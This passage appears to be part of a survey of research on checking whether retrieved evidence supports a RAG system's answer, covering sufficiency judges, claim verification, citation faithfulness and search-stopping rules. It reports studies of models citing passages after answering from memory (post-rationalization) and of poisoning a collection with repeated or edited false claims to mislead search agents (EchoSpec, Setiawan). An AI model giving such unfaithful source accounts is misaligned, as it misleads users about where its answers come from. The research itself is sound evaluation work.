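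Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE on the 3,149 pairs of evidence sets that two real retrievers returned for the same questions. RINSE averaged 0.813, Luna 0.800 and Self-RAG 0.674. Luna beat RINSE on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.899 to 0.840), and UPR did best on SQuAD 2.0. RINSE's advantage over the earlier local methods carries over to ordinary search results, but it loses most of its advantage over Luna.

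These sets had only five passages each. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 unrelated passages to both sides of the constructed pairs, RINSE's average score fell from 0.847 to 0.804. Reordering the passages had raised it slightly beforehand. Scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue barely changed, but the score on IIRC fell from 0.925 to 0.790. An operator who retrieves long lists of passages should therefore expect less accurate verdicts.

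RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one data-centre GPU, although one question in 20 takes more than 600. At the median speeds above, running it before the fastest generator with at least 7 billion parameters would save time only if it blocked more than about a quarter of all questions. For the slowest such generator, the threshold is about 4%. Most real answers are longer than 24 tokens and take longer to generate, so blocking a question would usually save more time.

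### Is the comparison with GPT-6 Luna fair?

Luna's yes-or-no labels tied on 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. RINSE almost never ties because its score can take any value. If it gives two sets 0.41 and 0.40, it earns a full point for a difference that might be too small to use.

Ties lowered Luna's accuracy substantially. If a judge ties on a share $t$ of pairs and orders a share $a$ of the rest correctly, its pairwise accuracy is $a(1-t) + t/2$. With 57% ties, accuracy can't exceed 0.715, so the 57% rate must come from NeoQA, the only dataset on which Luna scored below 0.715. Solving for $a$ shows that Luna correctly ordered about 91% of the NeoQA pairs it didn't tie. The same calculation gives at least 99% on the new Wikipedia articles, so ties explain almost all of Luna's shortfall there. A version of Luna that gave graded scores might well have beaten RINSE.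 Joren and colleagues suggested a graded judge as future work.

A tie is still a failure for a gate. If both sets are labelled "sufficient", the gate lets an insufficient one through, and if both are labelled "insufficient", it blocks a sufficient one. For a yes-or-no judge, pairwise accuracy equals the average of the share of sufficient sets it accepts and the share of insufficient sets it rejects, with each set counted once for every pair it appears in. Luna's 0.784 therefore measures its decisions, whereas RINSE's 0.837 measures only how well it ranks the sets.

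The same average for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 115 human-labelled cases is 0.93. Luna scored far lower on the six datasets, even though it is more than two years newer and used the same prompt. The paired cases may be harder, and some of their labels are probably wrong, since Joren and colleagues found that many standard questions come with insufficient passages. Either way, an operator shouldn't expect 93% accuracy on other kinds of evidence.

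Luna is the cheapest model in its family, though Chen and colleagues call it a frontier model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a lower-tier model for common tasks that need less intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a hundredth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. Luna was also given only the first 1,600 characters of each passage, so it could have missed facts later in a passage. The comparison therefore doesn't show how RINSE would compare with the best available judge.

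Luna's price also weakens the argument that prompted judges are too expensive, because checking 2,000 tokens of passages with 500 tokens of reasoning would cost about 45 cents per thousand questions. RINSE's stronger advantages are that it can run without sending private documents to another company and usually adds only a few hundredths of a second.

To use RINSE as a gate, an operator has to choose a threshold that works across different questions, which pairwise accuracy doesn't test. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using their training data, the 12 generators still answered 51.1% of the insufficient cases on average, down from 63.6% without the gate.

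## Checking a drafted answer against all the passages

A system can also have the generator draft an answer and then check whether the evidence set supports it. This gives the checker a definite statement to test, such as "The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969."

### Whether a draft makes the judgement easier

*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines a task called Answering with Faithfulness. A system receives a question and some passages, and returns an answer with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passages support it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that the passages support, so one minus precision is the selective risk when "bad" means unsupported. Recall is the number of supported answers the system accepts, divided by the number of questions the passages could answer.

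Suppose the passages are sufficient for 80 of 100 questions and the generator writes supported answers to 60 of those 80. If the checker accepts 50 of the 60, along with 10 unsupported answers, precision is 50/60, or 83%, and recall is 50/80, or 62.5%. A perfect checker could raise recall only to 75%, because the generator didn't write supported answers to the other 20 questions with sufficient passages.

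Filice and colleagues compared two kinds of check using six open models and about 11,000 questions. For the first, they asked the generator, before it drafted anything, whether the passages contained an answer. For the second, they tested after drafting whether any passage entailed the statement that the draft was the answer to the question. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 when the generator reasoned about the passages before answering.

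| Generator | No check | Check before drafting | Check after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 61.8 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 66.2 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

Checking after drafting worked better for every generator, though sometimes only slightly. For the smaller generators, a separate model trained on entailment did the later check, which may explain part of their gain. The two largest generators did both checks themselves and gained 0.6 and 4.2 points from checking later.

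The choice of check mattered more on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which half the questions came with insufficient passages. When the system answered from memory after a failed check, Llama 3 70B's accuracy improved by 10.4% with the later check and 7.4% with the earlier one.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that entailment of a draft barely beat chance at identifying sufficient evidence in NeoQA. Chen and colleagues used drafts from a much weaker model, but the type of question probably matters too. Taking the best passage's entailment score makes sense for the questions Filice and colleagues chose, which a single passage can answer, but not for multi-hop questions.

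### Why simple pooling fails

Pooling means combining the scores of separate passages into one. Suppose the draft is "1969" and the evidence set contains the birth passage but not the director passage. A checker might give the birth passage a support score of 0.82, since it contains the right year and is about a film director. If the system pools by taking the maximum, the whole set scores 0.82 and the draft passes, although no passage in the set links Bong Joon-ho to *Parasite*.

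Averaging has a different weakness, because off-topic passages can dilute a clear contradiction. Suppose the draft is "1972". One of five passages clearly contradicts it, with a refutation score of 0.90, while the other four are off topic and score 0.05 each. The average is (0.90 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.22, which looks like weak evidence against the draft.

An average also depends on how many irrelevant passages the retriever returns. If two needed passages each score 0.80 for support and all others score 0.05, the average is 0.35 in a set of five but only 0.125 in a set of 20. A set of five with one of the needed passages missing averages 0.20, so it would rank above the set of 20 that contains both.

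Qiu and colleagues measured both methods on HotpotQA-RAG v3, their benchmark of complete, incomplete and contradicting evidence. Taking the maximum was worse than averaging at identifying supported answers (F1 of 0.320 against 0.544) but better at identifying refuted ones (0.793 against 0.731), as one would expect if averaging dilutes a decisive refutation.

### How SURE-RAG combines the scores

SURE-RAG also starts by scoring passages separately, but it keeps more information about the scores and learns how to combine them.

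1. It represents the draft as a list of claims. A short answer such as "1969" is a single claim.
2. A small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, reads the question, one claim and one passage. It outputs three probabilities, which sum to 1, that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. It repeats this for every combination of claim and passage.
3. SURE-RAG summarises these probabilities in four groups of features. Coverage measures whether the central claims have support. Relation strength consists of the highest support, the highest refutation and the average neutral probability. Uncertainty measures how spread out the probabilities are and how far the passages disagree or conflict. The optional fourth group measures the uncertainty of the retrieval scores.
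4. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds up the features, gives the probabilities that the draft is supported, refuted or has insufficient evidence.
5. SURE-RAG subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of support:

$$s(q,a,E) = P(\text{supported}) - \beta\,u(q,a,E)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the draft and $E$ the evidence set. The penalty $u$ combines the uncertainty measures with any shortfall in coverage, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and $s$ reaches a threshold. For example, suppose two drafts each have a 0.70 probability of support, with penalties of 0.1 and 0.6. If $\beta$ is 0.5, their scores are 0.65 and 0.40, so only the first would pass a threshold of 0.5.

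None of these steps compares one passage with another, so it isn't obvious how SURE-RAG can detect a missing hop. The training labels may explain how. Qiu and colleagues label every passage that states a needed fact as supporting the answer, even if it supplies only one hop. The benchmark also averages exactly five passages per example, so the average neutral probability can act as a rough count of the needed passages. For example, if needed passages have a neutral probability of 0.15 and others 0.90, a set of five averages 0.60 when it contains both of two needed passages and 0.75 when it contains only one.

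Such a count can't show whether the passages fit together. If the birth passage gave 1969 as Greta Gerwig's birth year instead of Bong's, both passages might still look supportive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that harder multi-hop questions may require reasoning across passages. A count learned from sets of five passages may also work poorly for questions that need one or four.

### How much the extra features add

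The table shows results on HotpotQA-RAG v3, averaged over three training runs. The "pooled features only" row appears to use SURE-RAG's classifier without its other features. The model that reads all passages at once is also based on DeBERTa, but it takes the question, draft and joined passages as one text and predicts the label directly.

| Method | Macro-F1 | F1 for supported answers |
|---|---|---|
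| Maximum over passages | 0.5948 | 0.3203 |
| Average over passages | 0.6516 | 0.5444 |
| SURE-RAG, pooled features only | 0.8383 | 0.7788 |
| Model reading all passages at once | 0.8888 | 0.8496 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.8951 | 0.8465 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.9075 | 0.8662 |

Calibration uses separate development data to adjust the probabilities so that they better match how often the system is right. Without calibration, SURE-RAG's lead over the model that reads everything at once is smaller than that model's variation between training runs.

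Most of SURE-RAG's large lead over averaging seems to come from learning how to use the pooled scores. The rest depends on the retrieval scores attached to the benchmark's passages, which may be a cue left by how the benchmark was built. Without these retrieval scores, Macro-F1 falls to 0.8370, about the same as with pooled features only and well below the score of the model that reads everything at once. Replacing them with BM25 scores gives 0.8347. Removing the disagreement, conflict or coverage features one at a time doesn't lower Macro-F1.

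As Qiu and colleagues point out, even the reduced version easily beats averaging, but averaging is a weak baseline. When the systems have only the text to go on, reading the passages together works better than combining separate scores. SURE-RAG's remaining advantage is that an operator can inspect its features and see, for example, that one passage strongly refuted the draft.

GPT-4o scored 0.7284 on 438 of the examples. It had no training on this benchmark and had to label them without writing out its reasoning, whereas SURE-RAG was trained on examples built the same way. A newer model that could reason first would probably do better.

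To test SURE-RAG as a gate, Qiu and colleagues ranked the drafts by score and measured how many of those let through were unsupported.

| Coverage | Average over passages | SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2588 | 0.1642 |
| 50% | 0.3783 | 0.3600 |
| 70% | 0.5350 | 0.5457 |

If a gate lets through 30 of 100 drafts, about five of those would therefore be unsupported with SURE-RAG and about eight with averaging. SURE-RAG has no advantage at 70% coverage, but this is a poor test of the method because all the methods come close to the lowest possible risk there. The published results imply that only about a third of the drafts are supported, so even a perfect gate that had to pass 70 of 100 would let through about 37 unsupported ones, a risk of 0.52.

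### Why the ranking reverses on HaluBench

Qiu and colleagues then applied SURE-RAG to HaluBench without retraining it. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes HaluBench as about 15,000 examples from areas such as finance, medical research and sports. Each has a question, a passage, an answer and a label for whether the answer is hallucinated. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.7389 at identifying hallucinated answers, compared with 0.3343 for SURE-RAG and 0.4863 for the best simple pooling method. Of the examples that only one of these two systems, GPT-4o and SURE-RAG, got right, GPT-4o got 291 and SURE-RAG got 113.

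SURE-RAG's success on HotpotQA-RAG v3 didn't carry over to different text and answers. Simple pooling did better using the same passage scores. SURE-RAG's classifier may have learned patterns specific to sets of five passages, such as roughly how many are needed, which wouldn't help with a single passage.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking sufficiency and detecting hallucinations are distinct problems. The reversal alone doesn't establish that, because SURE-RAG was trained for one of the two benchmarks and GPT-4o for neither. The same reversal could occur even if both benchmarks tested the same problem. Training SURE-RAG on examples like those in HaluBench would be a better test.

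The result also does not show that GPT-4o is a reliable gate, because F1 depends on how common bad answers are. If half the answers were bad, a checker that rejected everything would score 0.67.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues argue that work on hallucinations often conflates answers that depart from their passages with answers that are false. A support check can detect only departures from the passages. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited passages to support wrong answers. Three small models prompted to abstain where appropriate still answered 41.6% of the questions with edited passages, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Having the generator check for conflicts reduced the answer rate to 13.3% but discarded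 many correct answers to other questions. An entailment check kept more of the correct answers but failed when the model's memory and the edited passage supported the same wrong answer.

### Splitting longer answers into claims

Suppose a draft reads "Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in 1969 and studied sociology." If the evidence set contains only the director and birth passages, it supports the first two claims but not the third. Checking each claim separately lets the system remove only the part about sociology, whereas judging the sentence as a whole would lead it to reject all three claims.

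The split has to preserve what each claim means. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that attaches a citation to the word "tallest". The claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, which the single word doesn't convey. Likewise, "he was born in 1969" can't be checked without identifying who "he" is.

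Errors also accumulate across claims. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has about a 60% chance of passing in full. With 20 passages, checking each of those claims against every passage takes 200 comparisons. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small verification models can match large judges at a fraction of the cost, so checking every pair may still be practical.

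SURE-RAG's design allows an answer to contain several claims, but Qiu and colleagues tested it only on short answers with a single claim. Filice and colleagues also left out long answers, because passages can support part of a long answer, so a yes-or-no label doesn't fit.

### Whether citations support the claims

Many systems attach citations to a long answer so that readers can check each claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a recall score of zero to a claim that needs a citation but has none. Citation precision is the share of citations that are appropriate, and the *DEEPRUBRIC* judge accepts a citation if the source supports some key points of the claim. This suits multi-hop claims, such as the birth year of *Parasite*'s director. The passage that names the director and the passage that gives his birth year are both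 good citations, although neither is enough alone.

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate of support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the share of relevant pages stayed above 92%.

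Some of these failures may come from the method. Onweller and colleagues checked each cited page against the claim separately, so two pages that support a claim only when combined could both fail. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best score for citation quality was 65%. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a 2023 audit of generative search engines found that the citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences.

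A claim can have supporting evidence even when its citation fails. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. For each sentence an agent writes, their method first looks for supporting text in the agent's inputs. It then tests whether the support remains after removing uncited text, and again after keeping only the text whose sources the sentence itself cites. The method classifies a sentence as a hallucination if it fails the first test and as a citation problem if it fails only a later one.

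In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. A gate that treated every bad citation as missing evidence would therefore reject many claims that the agent's inputs supported. The method behind these figures matched human labels exactly on only 76% of 50 sentences.

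### Citations attached after the fact

A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the claim and causally influenced it. Checking that the source supports the claim can't establish that it influenced the claim.

To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources. They took a phrase that the model had cited, added it to another document, and asked the question again. In one example, they added "Carl Weathers", the name of the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that text for the actor's name.

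When the new answer still contained the original phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% drops to 39% if we also count cases where the phrase disappeared. The model could cite several documents at once, though, and in the *Rocky* example it added the new citation to its two original ones.

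In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that answer. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web text. In one case, the model had cited an article on Heath Ledger to support a claim about who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon made the model cite that summary instead, even though the article was still available.

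Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no better. Khan and Bhuyan gave them fixed passages, so agents that choose their own searches might behave differently. They acknowledge another interpretation, that a model told to answer from the passages may reasonably cite one that now contains its words. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of the model's internal state between the runs to see which parts affected its decision to cite. Much of the effect came from matching names between the question and the document. The state at the point where the model produced the answer was not among the strongest influences. This fits the idea that citing is partly separate from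 answering, but the study covers one small model and did not trace how that model arrived at its answers.

A gate that checks only the cited passage could therefore reject a supported answer, such as the one about Heath Ledger after its citation moved to the cartoon passage. Checking the whole evidence set avoids this. The system can then replace the citation with a passage that supports the claim, though the new citation still wouldn't show where the answer came from.

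An operator could test that by changing Bong's birth year in the passage to 1972 and asking again. If the answer changes to 1972, the model is evidently using the passage. If it stays at 1969, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the passage the first time and answered from memory once the two disagreed. Wallat and colleagues left this kind of test to future work because it requires a better understanding of how the model reaches its decision.

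## Listing the facts a question needs and searching for the missing ones

When a check rejects an evidence set or a draft answer, it often shows only that something is missing. A system that starts from a list of the facts the question requires can search for each one and report which ones it did not find. A list can also reveal a gap that is missed when the evidence set is judged as a whole.

Suppose a user asks whether *Parasite* or *Snowpiercer* came out first. One retrieved passage says that *Parasite* came out in 2019, and another describes the plot and cast of *Snowpiercer* but gives no date. Because the passages cover both films and contain a year, a judge that gives one verdict on all of them together could easily accept them. Zhang and Sun use a comparison like this to introduce Certify, their October 2026 system. Certify lists both release dates as requirements and marks the *Snowpiercer*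 date as missing until a passage supplies it.

### Both facts or either one

The list also has to record how the facts combine. Comparing the films requires both dates, but Bong Joon-ho's country of birth can be established in two ways. One passage might state it directly, or one might say he was born in Daegu and another that Daegu is in South Korea.

Certify stores the dependencies between facts as rules of the form "if all of these facts hold, then this one follows". Several rules can lead to the same fact, which covers the "or" cases. A graph with only arrows from each fact to whatever it helps establish doesn't distinguish "A and B yield C" from "A or B yields C". Zhang and Sun prove that any method that uses only the arrows is wrong at least half the time on an even mix of "and" cases and their "or" versions, where the two versions call for different verdicts.

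The test used logs of text-adventure games, whose rules determine exactly which earlier actions made a later one possible. Certify's logic found every set of enabling actions. A method that had all the links between actions, but ignored whether several earlier actions were required together, found 58.6% of the sets that were at least two steps deep.

The distinction matters much less for ordinary multi-hop questions. Most are chains in which the system looks up one fact after another, so Certify's logic amounts to checking that every lookup succeeded. Using that simpler check would have changed only 0.5% to 6.5% of Certify's decisions.

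### How Certify works

1. A language model that sees only the question breaks it down into single-fact questions, which can refer to earlier answers. For the birth year of *Parasite*'s director, these are "Who directed *Parasite*?" and "When was #1 born?", where #1 stands for the director's name. A comparison also needs a final step that the model works out from the facts found.
2. Certify fills in the answers it has and searches for each fact separately. The second search is therefore "When was Bong Joon-ho born?", which shares a name with the passage it needs. Certify retrieves five passages, then five more, then ten, and stops after the first round in which a passage answers the question.
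3. To link passages to facts, the model reads one passage at a time and either extracts an answer or reports that there is none. If passages disagree, Certify uses the answer that most of them give.
4. Certify checks that the passage concerns the right entity. A link passes if every significant word of the passage's title appears in the question, as "Bong Joon-ho" does here. If no supporting passage has such a title, the model has to confirm that a passage gives this answer for exactly the entity in question.
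5. Certify then applies forward chaining. It takes the linked facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results and repeats until nothing new follows. The evidence is sufficient if this produces an answer to the original question and every lookup behind that answer passed the entity check. The chaining requires no language model.
6. If the evidence is sufficient, Certify drops every passage it can do without and gives the rest to the generator, along with the derivation. Otherwise it abstains and names the fact it could not establish.

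Zhang and Sun illustrate this with a question about which film's director was born later, *Je Fais Le Mort* or *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*. Certify needed four lookups and a comparison. It found that Jean-Paul Salomé was born in 1960 and Paul Martin in 1899, and answered from four passages. On an unanswerable version of the question, with the deciding evidence deleted, Certify abstained and named "When was Jean-Paul Salomé born?" as the open question, while three competing systems gave an answer. The example is favorable to Certify because it comes from 13 cases that Certify decided correctly and at least two search agents got wrong.

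### What the guarantee requires

Certify's guarantee assumes that the searches retrieve the passages containing the needed facts, that the list of requirements is correct, and that the links are exact, meaning Certify credits a passage with a fact if and only if the passage states it. Under these conditions, Certify always recognizes sufficient evidence unless the entity check wrongly rejects a link. Any evidence set it answers from is sufficient and contains no unnecessary passages.

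A retrieval failure alone can only cause a needless refusal. Errors in the requirements or the links are more dangerous because they can cause the system to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

Retrieval met its condition for 95.1% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 52.8% on MuSiQue. The requirement lists seem good enough, since replacing them with lists based on the datasets' annotations didn't improve an earlier version of Certify.

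Links are a bigger problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded samples of links and marked those with a matching title correct 96.7% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.7% on MuSiQue. The entity check is useful, since only 20.0% of the links it rejected on 2WikiMultiHopQA were correct. But an answer often depends on several links, and 14% of sampled answers to answerable questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% on MuSiQue relied on at least one that Gemini graded as wrong. Gemini may be a little strict, because one of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing Gemini's grades and accepted more links. Even so, the conditions for the guarantee evidently fail for many MuSiQue answers.

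### How often Certify decides correctly

Zhang and Sun scored systems by decision accuracy (correct answers to originals plus abstentions on twins). Two of the systems they compared with Certify also have explicit stopping rules. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that identifies what is missing after each search. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) stops a search agent when its evidence matches every claim on a list. Both systems normally answer when their search budget runs out, but Zhang and Sun had them abstain instead, which improved their scores.

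The table also includes variants that combine the evidence from one system with a different judge. All figures are percentages.

| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA: decision accuracy | 2WikiMultiHopQA: twins answered | MuSiQue: decision accuracy | MuSiQue: twins answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | 78.7 | 8.2 | 60.4 | 7.6 |
| S2G-RAG | 58.8 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 9.4 |
| HALT | 52.0 | 1.9 | 50.9 | 0.9 |
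| Search-R1 | 38.2 | 90.4 | 32.1 | 81.5 |
| Always abstaining | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Search-R1, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging its evidence | 78.0 | 5.2 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Search-R1, with Qwen3-8B judging its evidence | 71.0 | 10.3 | 57.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B judging Certify's links | 75.8 | 14.1 | 61.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B judging Certify's passages and requirement list | 52.9 | 39.8 | 49.2 | 27.2 |

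S2G-RAG and HALT were the only two of the eleven baselines to beat always abstaining on either dataset.

Certify's huge lead over Search-R1 is a poor measure of how good Certify's gate is, because Search-R1 has no gate. Search-R1 is trained by reinforcement learning to search and then answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that the leading search agents mostly learn from a reward based only on whether the final answer was right.

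Certify's coverage was 44.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22.8% on MuSiQue. These figures include the twins, so a perfect system would score 50%. From these figures, Certify answered about 80% of the answerable questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 38% on MuSiQue. Failed retrieval explains much of the difference. The entity check also contributes, because facts in MuSiQue often appear on pages whose titles name neither the subject nor the answer.

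Because of its caution, Certify answered fewer of the answerable MuSiQue questions in the pairs correctly than Search-R1 did (28.4% compared with 45.7%). Half of the questions in the pairs were unanswerable. If fewer than about 19% had been, Search-R1 would have had the higher decision accuracy.

When Certify abstained on a twin, it named the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases where the researchers could trace that fact, compared with 48.2% for picking a requirement at random. These traceable cases made up 59% of its abstentions on twins.

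### Where the gain comes from

A strong judge can match Certify without a requirement list. Zhang and Sun had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the passages that Search-R1 retrieved, using Joren and colleagues' prompt, and kept only the answers whose evidence it accepted. This method scored about the same as Certify on every dataset. When the prompt used to generate Certify's requirement lists contained different examples, Certify fell 2.7 points behind this method.

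The variants that use Certify's own evidence suggest that most of its gain comes from searching for and linking facts one at a time, and that the logic applied afterwards adds little. Qwen3-8B did no better than about 50% when it judged all of Certify's passages with the requirement list beside them. When it instead received a table of the answers linked to each requirement, it scored 75.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 61.0% on MuSiQue. Replacing Qwen3-8B as the judge with forward chaining added 2.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and lost 0.6 on MuSiQue.

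Removing unneeded passages also helps the generator. On answerable questions that Certify chose to answer, Qwen3-8B was right 80.0% of the time when given the selected passages and the derivation, compared with 56.7% when given everything retrieved. Part of this gain comes from the derivation, which states the value found at each step. On a slightly smaller set of questions, Qwen3-8B was right 74.0% of the time with the selected passages alone, compared with 59.3% with everything retrieved.

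These advantages matter to an operator who can only run a small model, because Search-R1 with Qwen3-8B as its judge did worse than Certify, which used Qwen3-8B throughout. But Certify made 17 model calls per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on MuSiQue, compared with four for Search-R1, mainly because it checks passages one by one. An operator with access to a strong judge may get equally good decisions with far fewer calls.

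Certify also does much worse when it searches the collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. On the pairs for which Zhang and Sun had verified that the original question's evidence was present, its decision accuracy with Qwen3-8B was 63.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 50.0% on MuSiQue, where always abstaining would do as well. Without the entity check, the accuracies would have been 50.4% and 45.8%. Most of the errors without the check came from pages about people and films with similar names, which are common in a collection that large.

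### Other ways to decide when to stop

S2G-RAG handles missing facts less formally. Li, Zou and colleagues give the example "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" The first search may find that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. After each search, a small model judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, fills in a short form with the missing entity and attribute. The system adds these to the original question to make the next query. On HotpotQA, removing this judge reduced the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 43.3% to 27.5%.

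The judge rejected evidence that had all the needed documents (31.60% of cases) more often than it accepted evidence that lacked some of them (6.44%). Some of those rejections may be correct, because the judge reads only selected sentences, which may not include the needed one. By default, S2G-RAG answers after four searches whatever the judge concludes, so the judge directs the search but cannot prevent an answer. Li, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the form may not capture questions that connect several entities. A comparison of two films could be one such question.

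HALT stops searching only when every claim on its list has a match. A language model writes the list by predicting from the question which claims the evidence should contain, and a small verifier compares each claim with the retrieved sentences. This works when an answer needs all the claims, but it can't express two alternative ways to reach an answer. Stopping at the first match would be far too early, since roughly three-quarters of questions on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA had a match after a single search.

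Roh and Han mainly wanted to avoid unnecessary searches. They tested HALT on an agent with 3 billion parameters that used its whole search budget on 78% to 88% of questions. HALT reduced searches by 2% to 18% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. When the claims came from the datasets' annotations, the reduction was 20% to 45%, so better lists of claims would avoid many more searches.

A 7-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem and often stopped before HALT found all the claims. When Roh and Han made it continue on the 511 HotpotQA questions where this happened, exact matches rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Always using the full budget took more searches and gave 31.1%.

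HALT was also much less effective in a large collection. When it searched all of Wikipedia for HotpotQA questions, it found every claim for only 6.4% of them, even with the annotated claims. Answers to those questions matched the reference 39.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% overall. A system that answered only when HALT found every claim would therefore give better answers but decline almost every question.

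A system can also stop when it is confident in its answer, without checking for particular facts. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) drafts an answer from five passages and adds five more if its confidence is below 0.6, for up to three rounds. Most of the confidence score comes from the model's token probabilities or from how often repeated attempts agree. With Claude Haiku, this method raised exact matches from 35.5% to 40.0% on 200 trivia questions but barely changed the result on HotpotQA. The score helped identify bad answers, since none of Claude's 61 low-confidence trivia answers matched the reference. But confidence doesn't show that the passages support an answer, and the similarity between the answer and the passages, which Kamthan included as a sign of support, didn't predict correctness. AB-RAG also returns an answer when its budget runs out, so it would need another rule to abstain.

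### Agents that don't act on their own judgements

Asking an agent whether its evidence is useful doesn't ensure that it will act on the answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned passages from unrelated questions. Where they recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called a failing search's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer at most 7% of questions. Mostly they kept searching until they ran out of actions.

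Instructions changed when the agents stopped but did little to make stopping depend on the evidence. When told their budget, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters tended to wait until the last permitted action to answer. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving success. Adding "answer after five useless results" to the prompt worked only partly. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar finding from a separate study, in which models relied on cues such as the number of turns instead of checking for the decisive fact.

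The rule worked when the software running the agent enforced it. After the fifth useless result, the software removed every option except answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%. In this test, a correct answer from memory could count as a success. A system that requires support from the passages could apply the same limit but make the agent abstain instead of answering.

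### Repeated claims can end a search too early

Agents also stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* cites the SeekBench benchmark, on which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. One cause may be that agents stop at the first passage that states an answer, even if the passage gives no support for it.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this by adding paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection that still contained the true evidence. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers agents had previously got right. Search-R1 also averaged 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5. Copies of a true claim reduced the number of searches by about the same amount.

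The copies seem to work mainly by keeping agents from retrieving the original evidence. When agents retrieved that evidence despite eight copies, they switched to the false answer on 25% to 34% of the questions they had previously got right. When they didn't retrieve it, they switched on 70% to 85%. Part of this gap may exist because evidence is easier to find for easier questions.

Certify probably has the same weakness, because it stops searching for a fact after the first round that supplies an answer. If several pages about Bong Joon-ho repeated the wrong birth year, they could pass the entity check and end the search before Certify retrieved a page with the correct year.

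### What more searching does to abstention

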